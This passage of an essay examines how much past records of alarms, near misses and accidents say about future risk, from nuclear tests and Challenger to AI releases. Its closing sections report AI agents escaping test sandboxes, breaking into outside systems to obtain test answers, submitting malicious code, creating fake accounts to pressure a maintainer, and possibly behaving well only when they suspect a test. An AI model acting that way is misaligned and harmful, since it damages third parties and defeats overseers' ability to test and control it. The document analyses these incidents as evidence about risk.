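How far the past record applies to AI depends on why attacks were rare. AI may not change much if few people had a motive, but if the main obstacle was a lack of skill, AI could remove it. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had motive, money and trained scientists. It killed at least 13 people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, but its attempts at biological weapons failed. That suggests a lack of skill was part of the reason attacks were rare, though one cult is a very small sample.

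### Was GPT-2 a false alarm?

The best-known AI warning that did not come true was from OpenAI. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text, but withheld the full version because it worried that people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others and automate spam. Newspapers reported that OpenAI had built an AI too dangerous to release. The company then released larger and larger versions, ending with the full model on 5 November, and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

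OpenAI did not predict a catastrophe when it released GPT-2 in stages. It called the staged release an experiment, partly to practise caution before models became more dangerous. Little misuse followed, but that alone doesn't show that the worry was unfounded, because the delay might have prevented misuse.

In August 2019, two graduate students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released their own copy of the full-sized GPT-2. Anyone who wanted to misuse GPT-2 could have used theirs, and no wave of misuse followed. This is fairly good evidence that the risk from the model was small and that OpenAI's last few months of delay in releasing it prevented very little.

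The absence of the feared harm from GPT-2 is poor evidence about later models. Within a few years, language models wrote well enough to be useful to spammers and fraudsters, much as OpenAI had feared. Like Sutskever's 2017 forecasts, the warning was roughly right about the direction but wrong about the date. Holding back GPT-2 delayed researchers' access to the full model by nine months. OpenAI also lost some credibility, which may matter more if it has to give a more serious warning.

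### Setting fire to the air

At a meeting in Berkeley in the summer of 1942, the physicist Edward Teller suggested that an atomic bomb might be hot enough to fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air. If the fusion released enough heat to fuse nuclei in the surrounding air, the reaction would spread around the world. Another physicist, Hans Bethe, soon found reasons to think this would not happen.

Three Manhattan Project scientists wrote up the full argument in 1946. For the reaction to spread, each newly heated region of air has to gain more energy from fusion than it loses. But the nuclei quickly pass their energy to electrons, which radiate it, and the radiation escapes through the transparent air. The scientists deliberately exaggerated how readily nitrogen would react, and losses still exceeded gains at every temperature. The gap was smallest at around 100 billion degrees, where losses were about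 1.6 times gains, and no bomb then under consideration could heat enough air to anywhere near that temperature.

Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, considers this a fairly definitive refutation, although the scientists recommended further work because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support. The alarm about the atmosphere was therefore false, and physicists had good grounds for saying so before the test. The harmless outcome adds almost nothing to their case, because nobody would have survived to report a catastrophe.

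It is less clear how much risk the project's leaders would have accepted. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Arthur Compton, who had run the project's Chicago laboratory. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes its line that it would be better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind. But Buck also reported that Compton would have gone ahead if the chance of ending mankind was no more than three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower.

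Kent could find no calculation that would produce such a number. When he asked Bethe about it through an intermediary in 2000, Bethe thought that Compton had made it up and that it was far too large. Compton seems never to have corrected the interview, so he may have believed the number. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million risk of killing everyone amounts to an expected loss of about 7,000 lives, not counting anyone born later.

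Physicists handled a later alarm less carefully. Around 1999, some people feared that a new particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York might create a form of matter that would consume the Earth. A team of physicists replied that cosmic rays had caused similar collisions on the Moon for 4.5 billion years without destroying it. They used this to calculate upper limits on the risk, and wrote that even a limit of about one in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". In a world of 6 billion people, a risk at that limit would mean an expected loss of 600,000 lives.

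The true risk was probably far smaller, because the limit was only an upper bound and there were strong theoretical reasons to think the dangerous matter could not form. The team withdrew its reassuring remarks after Kent objected, but as far as he knew, Brookhaven never sought new approval based on the revised paper. The collider started up in 2000 and ran for about 25 years without harming anyone, but that doesn't make the original reassurance any better.

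### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*, scientists predicted a yield of 6 to 7 megatons, but the actual yield was 15. Fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and reached islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died that September. The public outcry contributed to the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere.

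Brookings' *Castle Bravo* gives the usual explanation, that the designers underestimated how much the bomb's lithium fuel would add to the explosion. Natural lithium has two forms, lithium-6 and the more common lithium-7. The designers knew that neutrons produce tritium, a powerful fusion fuel, from lithium-6. In the usual account, they treated lithium-7 as nearly inert, but the fast neutrons in the explosion produced tritium from it too.

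The story is plausible. On the day of the test, a physics journal published one of the first measurements of this reaction, and the measured value was about seven times too low. By July, Los Alamos had a figure close to the modern one. Rhodes repeats the story in *Dark Sun*, his sequel to the history that Anthropic's employees read.

But Bates and Chadwick (2024), both at Los Alamos, argue in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project* that this explanation is false. When they simulated the explosion with modern software, lithium-7 did not contribute very significantly to the yield. At their request, colleagues at Livermore, the other American weapons laboratory, checked with different software and got similar results. Bates and Chadwick suspect that the 1954 calculations misjudged how materials behave under extreme pressure and heat, but few records survive from the time,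 and the real reason may never be fully understood.

Because of the lithium story, people who drew lessons from Bravo could believe for 70 years that scientists had found and corrected their mistake within months. If Bates and Chadwick are right, the experts misjudged the bomb and then misidentified the reason for their error.

Bravo was one of six bombs that Los Alamos and Livermore exploded in the Castle series that spring, and most of the other predictions were also far off. Four of the six bombs produced well over their original predictions, one produced about a ninth of its prediction, and only one came close. Errors of this size do not undermine the calculation about the atmosphere, even though its margin was only 1.6 to 1 at its narrowest. That margin already assumed the worst about nitrogen, and it applied only at a temperature that no bomb could produce in a large volume of air.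 The Castle calculations had no such margin because the designers were trying to predict the most likely yield.

### Accidents that did not become disasters

On 24 January 1961, a B-52 bomber carrying two hydrogen bombs broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina. One bomb's parachute opened, and the bomb went through most of the steps that lead to an explosion. In 1969 Parker Jones, who supervised nuclear safety work at Sandia National Laboratories, concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented disaster. He thought a short circuit during the break-up could credibly have armed the bomb.

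On 26 September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched one missile, then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, and ground radar had detected none. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflecting off clouds for rocket exhaust.

Nothing exploded in either case, just as the atmosphere did not ignite in 1945. But a bomb could have ignited the atmosphere only if well-tested physics had been wrong, while an explosion at Goldsboro might have required only one damaged wire.

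The number of such accidents allows a rough calculation. The US Defense Department listed 32 serious accidents involving nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980, none of which caused a nuclear explosion. If every accident had carried the same risk r, the chance of that record would be (1 − r)³²:

| Risk of a nuclear explosion per accident | Chance of 32 accidents without one |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 97% |
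| 1% | 72% |
| 5% | 19% |
| 9% | 5% |

The record makes a risk of 9 percent or more unlikely, but it barely distinguishes 0.1 percent from 1 percent. The true risks also varied widely, because some of the bombs had no nuclear core on board and could not have produced a nuclear explosion.

The political scientist Scott Sagan studied such incidents for *The Limits of Safety* (1993) to find out which of two theories better explained the safety record of American nuclear forces. According to high reliability theory, organisations can run dangerous technology almost without accidents if they make safety a priority, add backups and train constantly. According to the sociologist Charles Perrow's normal accidents theory, serious accidents are inevitable in the long run when a system is complicated and its parts affect one another quickly. Sagan found many more close calls than the public knew about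 and concluded that the evidence fitted Perrow's theory better.

In some of Sagan's cases, safety measures created new dangers. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, a guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, which turned out to be a bear, and set off the sabotage alarm. Because of faulty wiring, the alarm that sounded at a base in Wisconsin was the signal for pilots to take off in fighters carrying nuclear weapons. An officer drove onto the runway flashing his lights to stop them.

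Defenders of high reliability theory can reply that somebody did stop the fighters, and that a system with many close calls and no disasters must have good safeguards. Sagan's evidence can't fully settle this, because he looked for failures and archives don't record every night when the alarms worked properly. But he showed that people who judged the system by its lack of accidental nuclear explosions had missed a great deal of danger.

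### Disasters that would leave no witnesses

An explosion at Goldsboro would have left many people alive to record it. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) considers catastrophes that might leave no one, such as a huge asteroid impact. If a catastrophe is certain to kill everyone, anyone looking back will find that it has never happened, no matter how likely it was. The paper describes such events as lying in an "anthropic shadow".

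In their simplest model, P is the probability that a catastrophe struck during some past period, and Q is the probability that humanity would survive it. Bayes' rule gives the probability that people who exist today have the catastrophe in their past:

P(catastrophe | we exist) = P × Q / (1 − P + P × Q)

Imagine 1,000 planets like ours, each with a 50 percent chance (P) of a catastrophe that people have a 10 percent chance (Q) of surviving. The catastrophe strikes 500 planets and leaves people alive on 50 of them. Observers therefore exist on 550 planets, but they can find traces of the catastrophe on only 50 of those, or 9 percent. Observers who treated these 550 planets as a fair sample would estimate the risk at 9 percent instead of 50, which is too low by a factor of 5.5.

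| Chance of surviving the catastrophe (Q) | Share of inhabited planets with one in their past | Factor by which this understates the true 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 1 |
| 90% | 47% | 1.06 |
| 50% | 33% | 1.5 |
| 10% | 9% | 5.5 |
| 1% | 1% | 50.5 |
| 0% | 0% | No limit |

Evidence that survivorship bias does not distort can help. In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) point out that if planets were often destroyed, most observers would live on planets that formed early. Because the Earth formed relatively late, they calculate with 99.9 percent confidence that natural catastrophes that would destroy a planet happen less than once in a billion years.

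In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), the philosopher Teruji Thomas accepts that we could never discover such a catastrophe in our past, but rejects the central claim that this biases our estimates in the way survivorship bias does.

Suppose the risk of a catastrophe was either 50 percent or 5 percent, and the chance of surviving one was 10 percent. We are alive and no catastrophe has happened. That outcome was 50 percent likely at the higher risk and 95 percent likely at the lower one, so it favours the lower risk by 1.9 to 1.

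Someone who takes their own existence for granted will get a different answer, because they compare only the planets that still have people. Among those planets, a clean record is 91 percent likely at the higher risk and 99.5 percent likely at the lower one, which favours the lower risk by only 1.09 to 1. This comparison leaves out that people are more likely to be alive if the risk is low (95.5 percent against 55 percent, a factor of 1.74). Multiplying 1.09 by 1.74 gives the full factor of 1.9, so the supposed bias disappears once survival is counted as evidence.

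Everyday cases support the objection. A hiker who eats an unfamiliar mushroom and feels fine has learned that it probably isn't deadly, even though a dead hiker could not have drawn the opposite conclusion. A defender of the anthropic shadow has to explain why our survival should not count as evidence in the same way. They might say that the universe contains so many inhabited planets that somebody was bound to be alive at this stage of history, and that we should treat ourselves as a random pick from those survivors. But this argument depends on a debatable reference class, and Thomas's view seems the safer guide for practical decisions.

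Even if Thomas is right that people should count their own survival as evidence, it doesn't prove that they were safe. In the example, odds of 1.9 to 1 would move someone who started out undecided to only 66 percent confidence in the lower risk.

The dispute matters much less for disasters that leave survivors. A nuclear war in 1983 would have killed enormous numbers of people, but some would probably have survived to study it. If people had a 90 percent chance of surviving a disaster, the model would understate a 50 percent risk of it by only 3 percentage points. The absence of nuclear war since the Soviet Union got the bomb in 1949 is therefore ordinary evidence that the risk was small, though fairly weak evidence. A yearly risk of 1 percent would give a 46 percent chance of 77 years without a war, and a yearly risk of 0.1 percent would give a 93 percent chance.

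Ćirković and colleagues wrote mainly about natural hazards, whose frequency scientists estimate from craters, volcanic ash and other traces. They note that the distant past generally offers little evidence about dangers people create. Advanced AI has no long record for a selection effect to distort, so the anthropic shadow adds little to the case for worrying about it. The simpler problem is that there is almost no relevant experience to use in estimating how often disasters would occur.

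### Critics choose their cases too

People who warn about technology also have favourite examples, including Castle Bravo, Goldsboro and Petrov. These stories tend to become exaggerated as people retell them. Petrov is often called the man who saved the world, but his report was only one step in a chain of command, and his superiors could also see that the radar showed nothing. Nobody knows how likely they would have been to launch if he had reported an attack.

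Critics can also choose which field they take examples from. Hatz finds that nuclear models are especially common in proposals about catastrophic risks from AI, while the European Union's AI Act draws on product safety law. The choice of field affects whether they find near-disasters or product recalls.

Many alarms were wrong. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. Famines killed millions in that decade, but not hundreds of millions, partly because farmers adopted more productive crops. A critic who tells only the story of leaded petrol is choosing examples selectively, as LeCun did with trains.

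Other warnings look wrong because people acted on them. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs, gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would damage the ozone layer. Governments agreed in 1987 to phase them out. In 2009 NASA scientists led a simulation of a world without that agreement, in which two thirds of the ozone was gone by 2065. Someone who looked only at today's ozone layer could conclude that Molina and Rowland had exaggerated.

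People can defend any failed prediction by claiming that the warning prevented the harm, so it is useful to check what happened where people ignored the warning. Before the year 2000, companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars fixing software that might misread the date. Some countries that did comparatively little, such as Italy, also had few serious failures. This suggests that at least some of the spending was unnecessary, although those countries relied less on old software and benefited from repairs by international suppliers.

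### What a fair list would contain

A fair list of past alarms would include warnings by a rule that ignored how they turned out. A researcher could take every warning about a new technology that appeared in certain newspapers and scientific journals in certain years, then record what each one predicted, how likely its author thought the harm was, and by when. The researcher would also need to know what people did about it and what happened where they did nothing. A few well-known alarms show why the last column matters:

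| Alarm | Response | Outcome | Evidence about the original risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol would poison the public, 1925 | Very little for about 50 years | Widespread harm | Lead levels in blood fell as countries removed it |
| A bomb would ignite the air, 1942 | Calculations | No ignition | Physics makes it practically impossible |
| CFCs would damage the ozone layer, 1974 | Worldwide phase-out | Slow recovery | The ozone hole appeared before the phase-out |
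| Gene splicing would create new diseases, 1974 | A pause, then strict laboratory rules | No known outbreak | None followed after regulators relaxed the rules |
| Computers would fail in 2000 | Costly repairs | Minor failures | Few failures where people did little |
| People would misuse GPT-2, 2019 | Nine-month staged release | No strong evidence of misuse | No wave of misuse after students released a copy |

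Three of the six outcomes involve no known harm, but only the evidence in the last column shows whether there was much danger to begin with. Judging the danger of CFCs by the outcome alone would be misleading.

Knowing what share of past warnings came true would not be enough to decide how to treat the next one. Suppose 5 warnings in 100 are correct and heeding each warning costs $1 million. Heeding all of them is worthwhile if the precautions work and prevent more than $20 million in harm for each correct warning. A low success rate can therefore justify ignoring warnings about minor nuisances even when there is a strong case for acting on warnings about pandemics.

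Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner carried out part of this exercise for a 2013 report by the European Environment Agency. They examined 88 alleged false alarms about health or the environment and found only four in which regulators had clearly acted against a danger that turned out not to exist. In many of the others, the risk was real or scientists were still unsure. But Hansen and Tickner counted a case only if it had led to regulation, which would exclude the fear that train passengers could not breathe. They also started with alarms already called false, so their count doesn't measure how often warnings in general come true.

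## What do organisations learn from their own successes and near misses?

An organisation that doubts other people's warnings can still consult its own record, and experience is often a good teacher. Levitt and March (1988), in *Organizational Learning*, cite research on aircraft factories, where the labour needed for each airframe fell as the factory built more of them:

Cₙ = C₁ × n^(−a)

If an aircraft factory's labour cost per airframe falls by about 20 percent with every doubling of output, the labour for the hundredth airframe costs 23 percent as much as for the first. A factory can learn like this because it builds many similar aircraft and soon sees what each one cost. A frontier lab releases a major model only a few times a year, each model differs from the last, and people may not know for years whether a release was a sound decision.

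### Feeling sure of the wrong lesson

Levitt and March call it superstitious learning when people feel strongly that they have learned something but are wrong about which actions led to which results. This happens easily when results hardly depend on what the organisation does. In very good times, for example, only an exceptionally bad routine ends in failure. A firm that keeps succeeding therefore credits whatever it was doing and stops trying anything else, so its habits depend mostly on early and fairly arbitrary choices.

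The leading AI labs have attracted a lot of money and customers since ChatGPT came out, even though they differ in how much they publish and how they test.

Promotion can make the problem worse. Levitt and March expect managers who were promoted for good results to overestimate how well they can control risk, and Denrell's model suggests that many of them were lucky.

Maurizio Zollo's *Superstitious Learning with Rare Strategic Decisions* (2009) examines American bank mergers, which are rare and hard to evaluate afterwards. When managers rated their earlier mergers as more successful, their next one tended to perform worse. If the earlier successes were just luck, the next merger should have been about average, so overconfidence is a reasonable explanation. But managers who feel successful may also attempt harder mergers.

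Practice can mislead an organisation too. Levitt and March describe a competency trap, in which a firm gets so good at an inferior method that a better one looks worse when someone tries it. For example, a lab with years of practice at testing finished models might reject a safer training method because its staff are not yet good at using it.

### Learning from one event or none

Some events are so rare that an organisation has to learn from a single case, or from none. *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) considers how organisations can learn more from a short history. They can study one event in detail, collecting everything people saw and several explanations of it. They can also study events that almost happened. For example, an airline that has never had a mid-air collision can study near collisions.

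Near collisions are hard to interpret. When a pilot narrowly avoids another aircraft, that is evidence both that collisions are a real danger and that pilots can avoid them. March and colleagues point out that organisations need their members to agree on what an event meant as well as interpret it correctly. Agreement helps members work together, but they can all agree on a false interpretation.

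Levitt and March also warn against pooling experience that isn't independent, so clean records from five similar labs may be little better evidence than a clean record from one. An organisation that changes its methods again before it has understood the last results tends to drift at random instead of improving.

### Booster damage before Challenger

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of its booster rockets, and hot gas leaked through. The sociologist Diane Vaughan traced the history of those rings in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996).

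The shuttle's design allowed for no damage to the O-rings, but hot gas eroded one on the second flight, in November 1981. Engineers found in tests that a ring could still seal with deeper erosion than they had seen, and classed the damage as an acceptable risk. When more damage appeared on later flights, they analysed it and accepted it too, citing the earlier safe flights as part of their case. By 1985 they treated damage that would have alarmed everyone in 1981 as routine. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance.

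Mike Mullane, a former shuttle astronaut, has used Vaughan's phrase "normalization of deviance" in talks to engineers. *Lessons, opportunities from NASA* (Hoske, 2013) reports one of these talks and describes NASA as having ignored engineers' predictions. In Vaughan's account, some engineers did argue against the Challenger launch the night before it, but engineers had also helped to approve the earlier flights. She found people following the rules and documenting their reasons, and little evidence that managers knowingly gambled with lives. If she is right, good procedures would not have been enough to protect NASA.

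The engineers who objected were worried about the cold. They and the managers looked mainly at flights with damaged rings, and these had taken place in both cool and warm weather, so temperature seemed not to matter. The presidential commission that investigated the accident added the undamaged flights:

| Temperature at the joint | Flights | Flights with O-ring damage |
|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 4 |
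| 66°F or above | 20 | 3 |

If temperature had made no difference, there would have been about a 1 in 300 chance that the four coldest flights were all among the seven damaged ones. Challenger took off at 36°F, 15 degrees colder than any earlier launch. This is survivorship bias in reverse, because the missing cases were the 17 undamaged flights.

### Near misses in experiments

*How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) reports experiments on whether people generally mistake luck for safety. Students, NASA employees and contractors rated a fictional project manager whose decisions led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. In the near miss, the spacecraft developed a fault but was unharmed because of the way it happened to be facing the sun. Participants rated the near-miss manager about as highly as the successful one, and rated both differently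 from the manager whose mission failed.

In another experiment, participants ran a simulated Mars rover and had to decide whether to drive through a severe storm, which carried a 40 percent chance of catastrophic wheel failure. Dillon and Tinsley gave everyone the same information about failures, but one group also read a paragraph about near misses in which the rover had come through storms unharmed. In a 2011 article for *Harvard Business Review*, Tinsley, Dillon and Peter Madsen reported that three quarters of that group chose to drive, compared with 13 percent of the others.

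Taking comfort from a good record is sometimes reasonable. Suppose people think the risk in a storm is equally likely to be 10 or 40 percent, an average of 25. After three safe crossings, Bayes' rule lowers the average to about 17 percent. Dillon and Tinsley considered this kind of updating as an explanation but concluded that it did not fit well. People felt safer without necessarily changing their estimate of the odds, so even someone with the right number in front of them can feel safer when the calculated risk hasn't changed.

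How reassuring a near miss should be also depends on what the lab already knew. Suppose an AI disaster requires a model to escape its test environment and the lab then to fail to contain it. The lab estimates that a model escapes in 1 test in 1,000 and that containment fails in 1 escape in 10, for a total risk of 1 in 10,000 per test. Then, within 200 tests, a model escapes and the lab contains it. Going by its own record, the lab should now estimate the escape rate at about 1 in 200. If its original estimate of containment failure carried as much weight as ten observations, the one success lowers that estimate only from 10 percent to about 9. The total risk is now about 1 in 2,200 per test, more than four times the original estimate.

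For a homeowner in a hurricane-prone area, a near miss can be more reassuring than alarming. Residents already know that hurricanes come, so when a house gets through one undamaged, they learn little about the weather but gain some evidence that the house can withstand a hurricane. A near miss is mostly a warning when the danger itself was unexpected.

Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin later found that people's response to a near miss depends on how they see it. Their abstract, which Schneier (2015) quotes in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, reports that people who see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur (a "resilient" near miss) then underestimate the danger and take more risks. When people see the same sort of event as a disaster that almost happened (a "vulnerable" near miss), the reassurance weakens or reverses. AIHA, an American association for workplace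 health and safety specialists, considers it an unequivocal finding that, overall, near misses reassure people far more often than they alarm them.

Tinsley argued in 2023 that many man-made disasters follow near misses that organisations could have learned from but didn't. Even so, near misses may rarely lead to disaster. If 9 disasters in 10 follow a near miss, but there are 1,000 near misses for every 10 disasters, fewer than 1 percent of near misses come before a disaster. Investigators work backwards from disasters, so the near misses they find are the ones that led to disaster.

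### What rocket failures taught

In *Failing to Learn?* (2010), Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai compared how much organisations learn from success and from failure, using orbital rocket launches around the world between 1957 and 2004. Organisations attempted more than 4,000 launches in that period, and the failures are nearly as well documented as the successes. Madsen and Desai used each organisation's earlier successes and failures to predict whether its next launch would fail. Organisations learned more from failures than from successes, and what they learned from failures faded more slowly.

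Organisations may learn more from failures because they investigate them more thoroughly. A lost rocket usually leads to an inquiry, a pause in launches and a redesign, while a successful launch rarely leads to any of these. An organisation that investigated its successes as thoroughly might learn just as much from them. Survivorship bias could also exaggerate how much organisations learn from failure. A programme that fails repeatedly and learns nothing will probably lose its funding, so later launches come mostly from programmes that fixed their rockets.

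Individuals may learn differently. A 2013 study of 71 heart surgeons by Diwas KC, Bradley Staats and Francesca Gino found that surgeons learned more from their own successes than from their own failures, but more from other surgeons' failures than from other surgeons' successes. Dahlin, Chuang and Roulet (2018), in *Opportunity, motivation and ability to learn from failures and errors*, cite the same study as evidence that a surgeon's own failures helped too. A surgeon can blame a death on how ill the patient already was, whereas after a rocket explodes, outside investigators usually check the organisation's explanation.

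The size of a failure also affected how much launch organisations learned. In October 2002 a piece of insulating foam came off the space shuttle Atlantis's fuel tank and dented a booster. The mission succeeded and NASA kept flying, because it had come to treat foam loss as normal, just as it had treated another recurring fault as normal before it lost Challenger in 1986. Two missions later, in January 2003, foam from Columbia's tank punched a hole in its wing, and the shuttle broke up on its return to Earth, killing all seven people aboard.

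Dahlin and colleagues call a case like Atlantis, where a bad process has a good outcome, a spurious success. They call the opposite, a bad outcome despite a good process, a spurious failure. When both are common, organisations find it hard to learn from results. This may help explain why transport has become much safer while hospitals have improved little, if at all. A derailment is plainly a failure, but a patient may die after excellent treatment or recover after a mistake.

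### The hot stove effect

Organisations can also draw too broad a lesson from early failures. Denrell and James March described this problem in 2001 and called it the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will afterwards avoid cold lids as well as hot ones.

Suppose a new method gains 3 points half the time and loses 1 point the other half, while the old method always gives 0. The new method is better by 1 point on average. Each organisation keeps using it as long as its total stays at zero or above. Half of all organisations lose on the first try and give up, and a few more give up after a bad run later, so about 54 percent eventually abandon the better method. Only those with good early luck use it long enough to learn how good it is, so the rest never discover that giving up was a mistake.

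Rare disasters have the opposite effect. A method might have a 99 percent chance of gaining 1 unit each time it is used and a 1 percent chance of losing 1,000. It would lose about 9 units per use on average, but 82 percent of organisations that used it 20 times would see only gains. Organisations that learn from experience therefore become too wary of methods that often cause small losses and too trusting of methods that very rarely cause disasters.

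In November 2022, Meta took down the public demonstration of Galactica, a language model for scientists, after three days of complaints that it made things up. ChatGPT came out two weeks later and was an enormous success, even though it also made things up. A company that concluded from Galactica that the public would not tolerate such mistakes would have been wrong. The setback does not seem to have deterred Meta for long, since it released its LLaMA models to researchers the following February.

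### Releasing models in order to learn

OpenAI's policy of iterative deployment is meant to help it learn from experience. Altman defended it in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (February 2023) as a way to give people time to adapt. The company also learns how people use and misuse its models. The alternative is to build in private and release something very powerful all at once, before anyone has had any practice.

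In *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), OpenAI says it now expects AI progress to be continuous, so the way to make the next model safe is to learn from the current one. It says that if AI instead made one sudden jump, treating today's models with extreme caution would be the only way to rehearse for it, and that it took this approach with GPT-2. In a 2023 essay, Altman accepted that the balance of benefits and harms could shift, and said the company would then significantly change its plans.

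In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, that made the model flatter users and encourage bad ideas. Users complained, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days. Iterative deployment had exposed a fault that the company's tests had missed. But OpenAI later admitted that some expert testers had thought the model seemed slightly off, and that it had gone ahead because trial users liked it. The company could have learned much of the lesson before releasing the update to millions of people.

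Iterative deployment suits harms that are frequent, quick to appear and reversible. There, a lab is somewhat like the aircraft factory. When the danger is a rare catastrophe, releasing models mostly produces a run of good results, from which the lab can learn little about the danger. OpenAI's defenders can reply that small warnings will probably come before a large disaster. That is plausible, but the lab then has to notice those warnings and treat them as warnings.

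### What a clean record can rule out

Statisticians have a simple rule for interpreting a run of trials without a failure. If each trial has the same independent chance p of disaster, the chance of n trials without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest risk that is still reasonably compatible with the record is the one that makes this chance 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, the solution is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. This approximation, called the rule of three, gives an upper limit with 95 percent confidence.

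| Trials without a disaster | Upper limit by the rule of three | Exact upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 25.9% |
| 20 | 15% | 13.9% |
| 100 | 3% | 2.95% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

From 20 clean releases alone, a lab therefore can't rule out a risk of about 15 percent per release. The true risk may be far lower, and the lab may have other reasons to think so. NASA had flown 24 shuttle missions without losing a crew before the Challenger disaster, which left an upper limit of about 12 percent per flight. Over the whole programme, it lost 2 shuttles in 135 flights, or 1.5 percent. At that rate, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row was about 70 percent.

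The rule assumes that somebody would notice a failure. If a lab notices only half of them, the limit for 20 clean releases doubles to about 30 percent. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a case the company had overlooked, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained access to a real outside system during a test in January 2026. The case went unnoticed for about seven months, which made Anthropic's record look cleaner than it was. The company's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed it, and staff found it only in August while collecting material for an outside evaluator.

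The rule also assumes that the trials are comparable, and successive AI models are not. A weak model may cause no disaster because it can't, which is no evidence about what a stronger one would do. Suppose the risk doubles with each release and the next one has a 50 percent chance of causing a disaster. The latest release then had a 25 percent chance, the one before it 12.5 percent, and so on. The chance that the last 20 releases all went well is still about 58 percent. If every release had carried a 50 percent risk, it would be about one in a million.

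Better safety methods could also make newer models less risky than older ones, which would make the old record too pessimistic. Counting releases can't show which is true. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) uses experience with earlier models as one of four reasons to think that its current models have no severe hidden flaw affecting their behaviour in general. The other three are experience with models deliberately trained to misbehave, an analysis of how the current models were trained, and direct tests. The report lists as a limitation that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow. Having four parts makes the argument stronger, but they could fail together if models behave well only when they suspect a test, and Anthropic acknowledges that this may happen more often than it believes.

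### Tests that went wrong in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test got out of their isolated environment and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were trying to get the answers to the test. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing which AI model was responsible, and OpenAI admitted on 21 July that the agents were its own (Willison, 2026, *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*).

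OpenAI had earlier signs of trouble. Its technical report on the incident describes agents using an internal system in unexpected ways to communicate with one another in May, and causing an outage in early July. Neither event harmed an outside company, so both were near misses of the kind that Dillon and Tinsley studied. Their importance is easier to see now than it was then, because a large company has many outages and most lead to nothing. Still, whatever OpenAI did in response did not prevent the intrusion.

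On 30 July Anthropic reported three incidents of its own, and the January case later brought the total to four. In all four, Claude gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests built by the same outside partner. The testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error left it connected. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

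The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported another incident on 4 August. It had given Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise and deliberately allowed it internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. In one case it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute said no harm resulted.

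Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is about 1 in 120 million, while nine in 43 is 21 percent, with a plausible range of roughly 11 to 35 percent. Most of the 481 million transcripts gave a model no opportunity to break into anything, so the lower rate doesn't show what happens when a model has both a reason and the means. The higher rate comes from one kind of exercise with the usual cybersecurity safeguards switched off, so it doesn't apply to ordinary users.

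### Warnings or reassurance?

Much of what the labs did next suggests they took the incidents as warnings. Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing down reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. Both labs published long accounts of what had gone wrong. Anthropic notified the organisations affected and arranged an outside review, and the UK institute no longer gives models internet access by default in its cybersecurity tests. Madsen and Desai's results suggest that organisations learn from failures that are public and followed by inquiries.

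OpenAI says that the safeguards in its public products would have detected the Hugging Face attack as unsafe. That may well be true, and it matters to anyone who uses those products. But OpenAI had switched some safeguards off for the test, so the incident is no evidence that they work. It had left the isolation on, and that failed. Emphasising the missing safeguards means treating the event as a disaster that could not have occurred, and that interpretation made people bolder in the near-miss experiments.

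Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic adds that it had described both faults in documents published with earlier models. This openness is to its credit, but it also means that the company kept using models it knew had these faults, much as NASA kept flying the shuttle after documenting damage to its O-rings.

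The UK institute replayed its scenario for a follow-up study in October. Telling Mythos 5 that its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often. Newer Claude models attacked less often, which could mean that Anthropic's changes were working. But they also said more often that they were being tested, so they may have behaved well because they thought it was a test.

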